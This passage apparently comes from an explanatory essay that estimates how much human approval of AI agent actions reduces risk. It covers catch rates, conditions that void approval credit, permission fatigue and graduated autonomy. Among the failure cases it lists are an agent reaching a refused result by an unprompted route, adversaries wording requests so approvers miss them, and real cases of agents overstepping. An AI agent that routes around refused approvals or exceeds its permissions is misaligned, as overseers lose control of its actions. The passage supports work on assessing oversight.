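For independent verification, the lower end of the range assumes moderate dependence and a basic error rate of 0.1. The upper end is 0.90 because of the process-safety limit, although the handbook's figures for active checks would allow a higher value. This row has the largest factors and the weakest evidence, so I would use the lower end until the team has tested its own approvers. If they catch all 29 planted requests in a test, that would support using the upper end for the kinds of harm the test included.

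None of these averages applies to an adversary, who can choose the type, wording and timing of a harmful request so that approvers are most likely to miss it.

Credit should also expire. Hsu and colleagues propose that a claim about an agent's reliability should carry an end date and a list of changes that void it, such as a new model, an additional tool, wider credentials or a weakened control. The same changes can alter coverage, how the prompts look and the approvers' habits, so an old catch rate may not apply to the current approval step.

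### When the credit should be near zero

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) calls approval substantive only if the reviewer can assess the action independently, can intervene before the harm, and can be identified in the record. The first two are about whether the approver can prevent anything, and they cover most of the cases in which an assessor should use a factor of 1, or very close to it:

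- The harmful action runs without a prompt, because of the product's defaults, a standing permission or a mode that skips checks.
- The harm happens before the approver answers, or the action goes ahead when nobody does.
- The prompt looks the same for a harmful action as for a harmless one.
- The approver has only the agent's summary to go on, or relies on the same faulty instructions as the agent.
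- Logs show that people approve faster than they could read, or planted requests nearly always get through.
- The approver lacks the knowledge to judge the request, or can't refuse in practice because of a deadline or a senior colleague.
- After a refusal, the agent can reach the same result by a route that triggers no prompt.

Any one of these is enough to give approval no credit for the harm it applies to, regardless of the rest of the process. A team might therefore give no credit for data leaks hidden in scripts but some for plain deletions.

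Bridges and Clark assume a 100% chance of failure if operators don't practise a response often enough or if the site keeps no record of the drills. For an agent approval step with no evidence either way, the published experiments justify slightly more than zero credit. A factor of 1.1 seems a fair default for routine prompts, and it is so close to 1 that it should rarely change a decision.

### Whether approval makes people grant wider powers

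An approval step with a small factor can easily do more harm than good if people rely on it. At a factor of 1.09, a team that then gives its agent new powers loses the whole benefit once those powers raise the expected harm by 9%. Access to a live database could plausibly raise it by far more. With the strongest version in the worked case, the expected harm would have to grow more than fivefold before the team was worse off.

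There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, because measuring it would require comparing what teams allow with and without an approval step. The available figures cover how people respond to the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. So people may also give an agent more power because the prompts annoy them, without having decided that the agent is safe.

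Automated review could have a similar effect by leading people to hand over more work. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users submit about 25% more code changes, though they may have been busier to begin with. If harmful attempts grew in proportion, a safeguard would need to reduce risk by a factor of 1.25 to break even. Routine human prompts don't reach that at a coverage of 0.6. Auto mode's reviewer would, if it performed as well in real work as it did on the testers' commands.

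Some guidance recommends deliberately widening an agent's powers. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes "graduated autonomy", in which an organization relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable if the proof comes from testing the agent or auditing its results. A long record of approvals doesn't prove reliability, because careless approvers would also approve an unreliable agent's actions.

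The safest approach in an assessment is to set the agent's permissions as if nobody would approve its actions, and then add the approval step. Hsu and colleagues make the related point that an agent acting without any approval may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person to step in, if the team has limited what the first agent can do and tested how it fails.

### What approval offers besides catching errors

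Approval may deter people from misusing an agent. An employee who wants to use one to copy a customer list may hesitate if a colleague must approve the export. Deterrence lowers R, the harm to expect before anyone reviews a request, rather than raising the catch rate. It requires a second person, since having to approve their own agent's requests deters nobody. The effect could be large in banks and hospitals, but I know of no measurement of it for AI agents, so an assessor has no basis for giving it a number.

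The third condition in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* is accountability. A record of who approved an action and what they saw at the time helps an organization find out what went wrong and change the process. It may also make approvers more careful. Any extra care would already show up in a catch rate measured under normal conditions, so it shouldn't get separate credit.

Holding the approver responsible can also be unfair. A person who clicks "allow" has little chance of preventing harm if the prompt hides the danger or is the two hundredth that day, yet the log records their name. It makes more sense to hold someone responsible for the approval step itself, including its coverage, prompts and test results.

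Refusals are also useful as data. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of agents overstepping, partly from employees' refusals, and used them to tune and test the model that now reviews actions in the employees' place. A team that stops asking people for approval loses this source of examples just as it begins to depend on an automated reviewer. It can still collect some examples by having people review a sample of the agent's actions, with enough time to do so properly.
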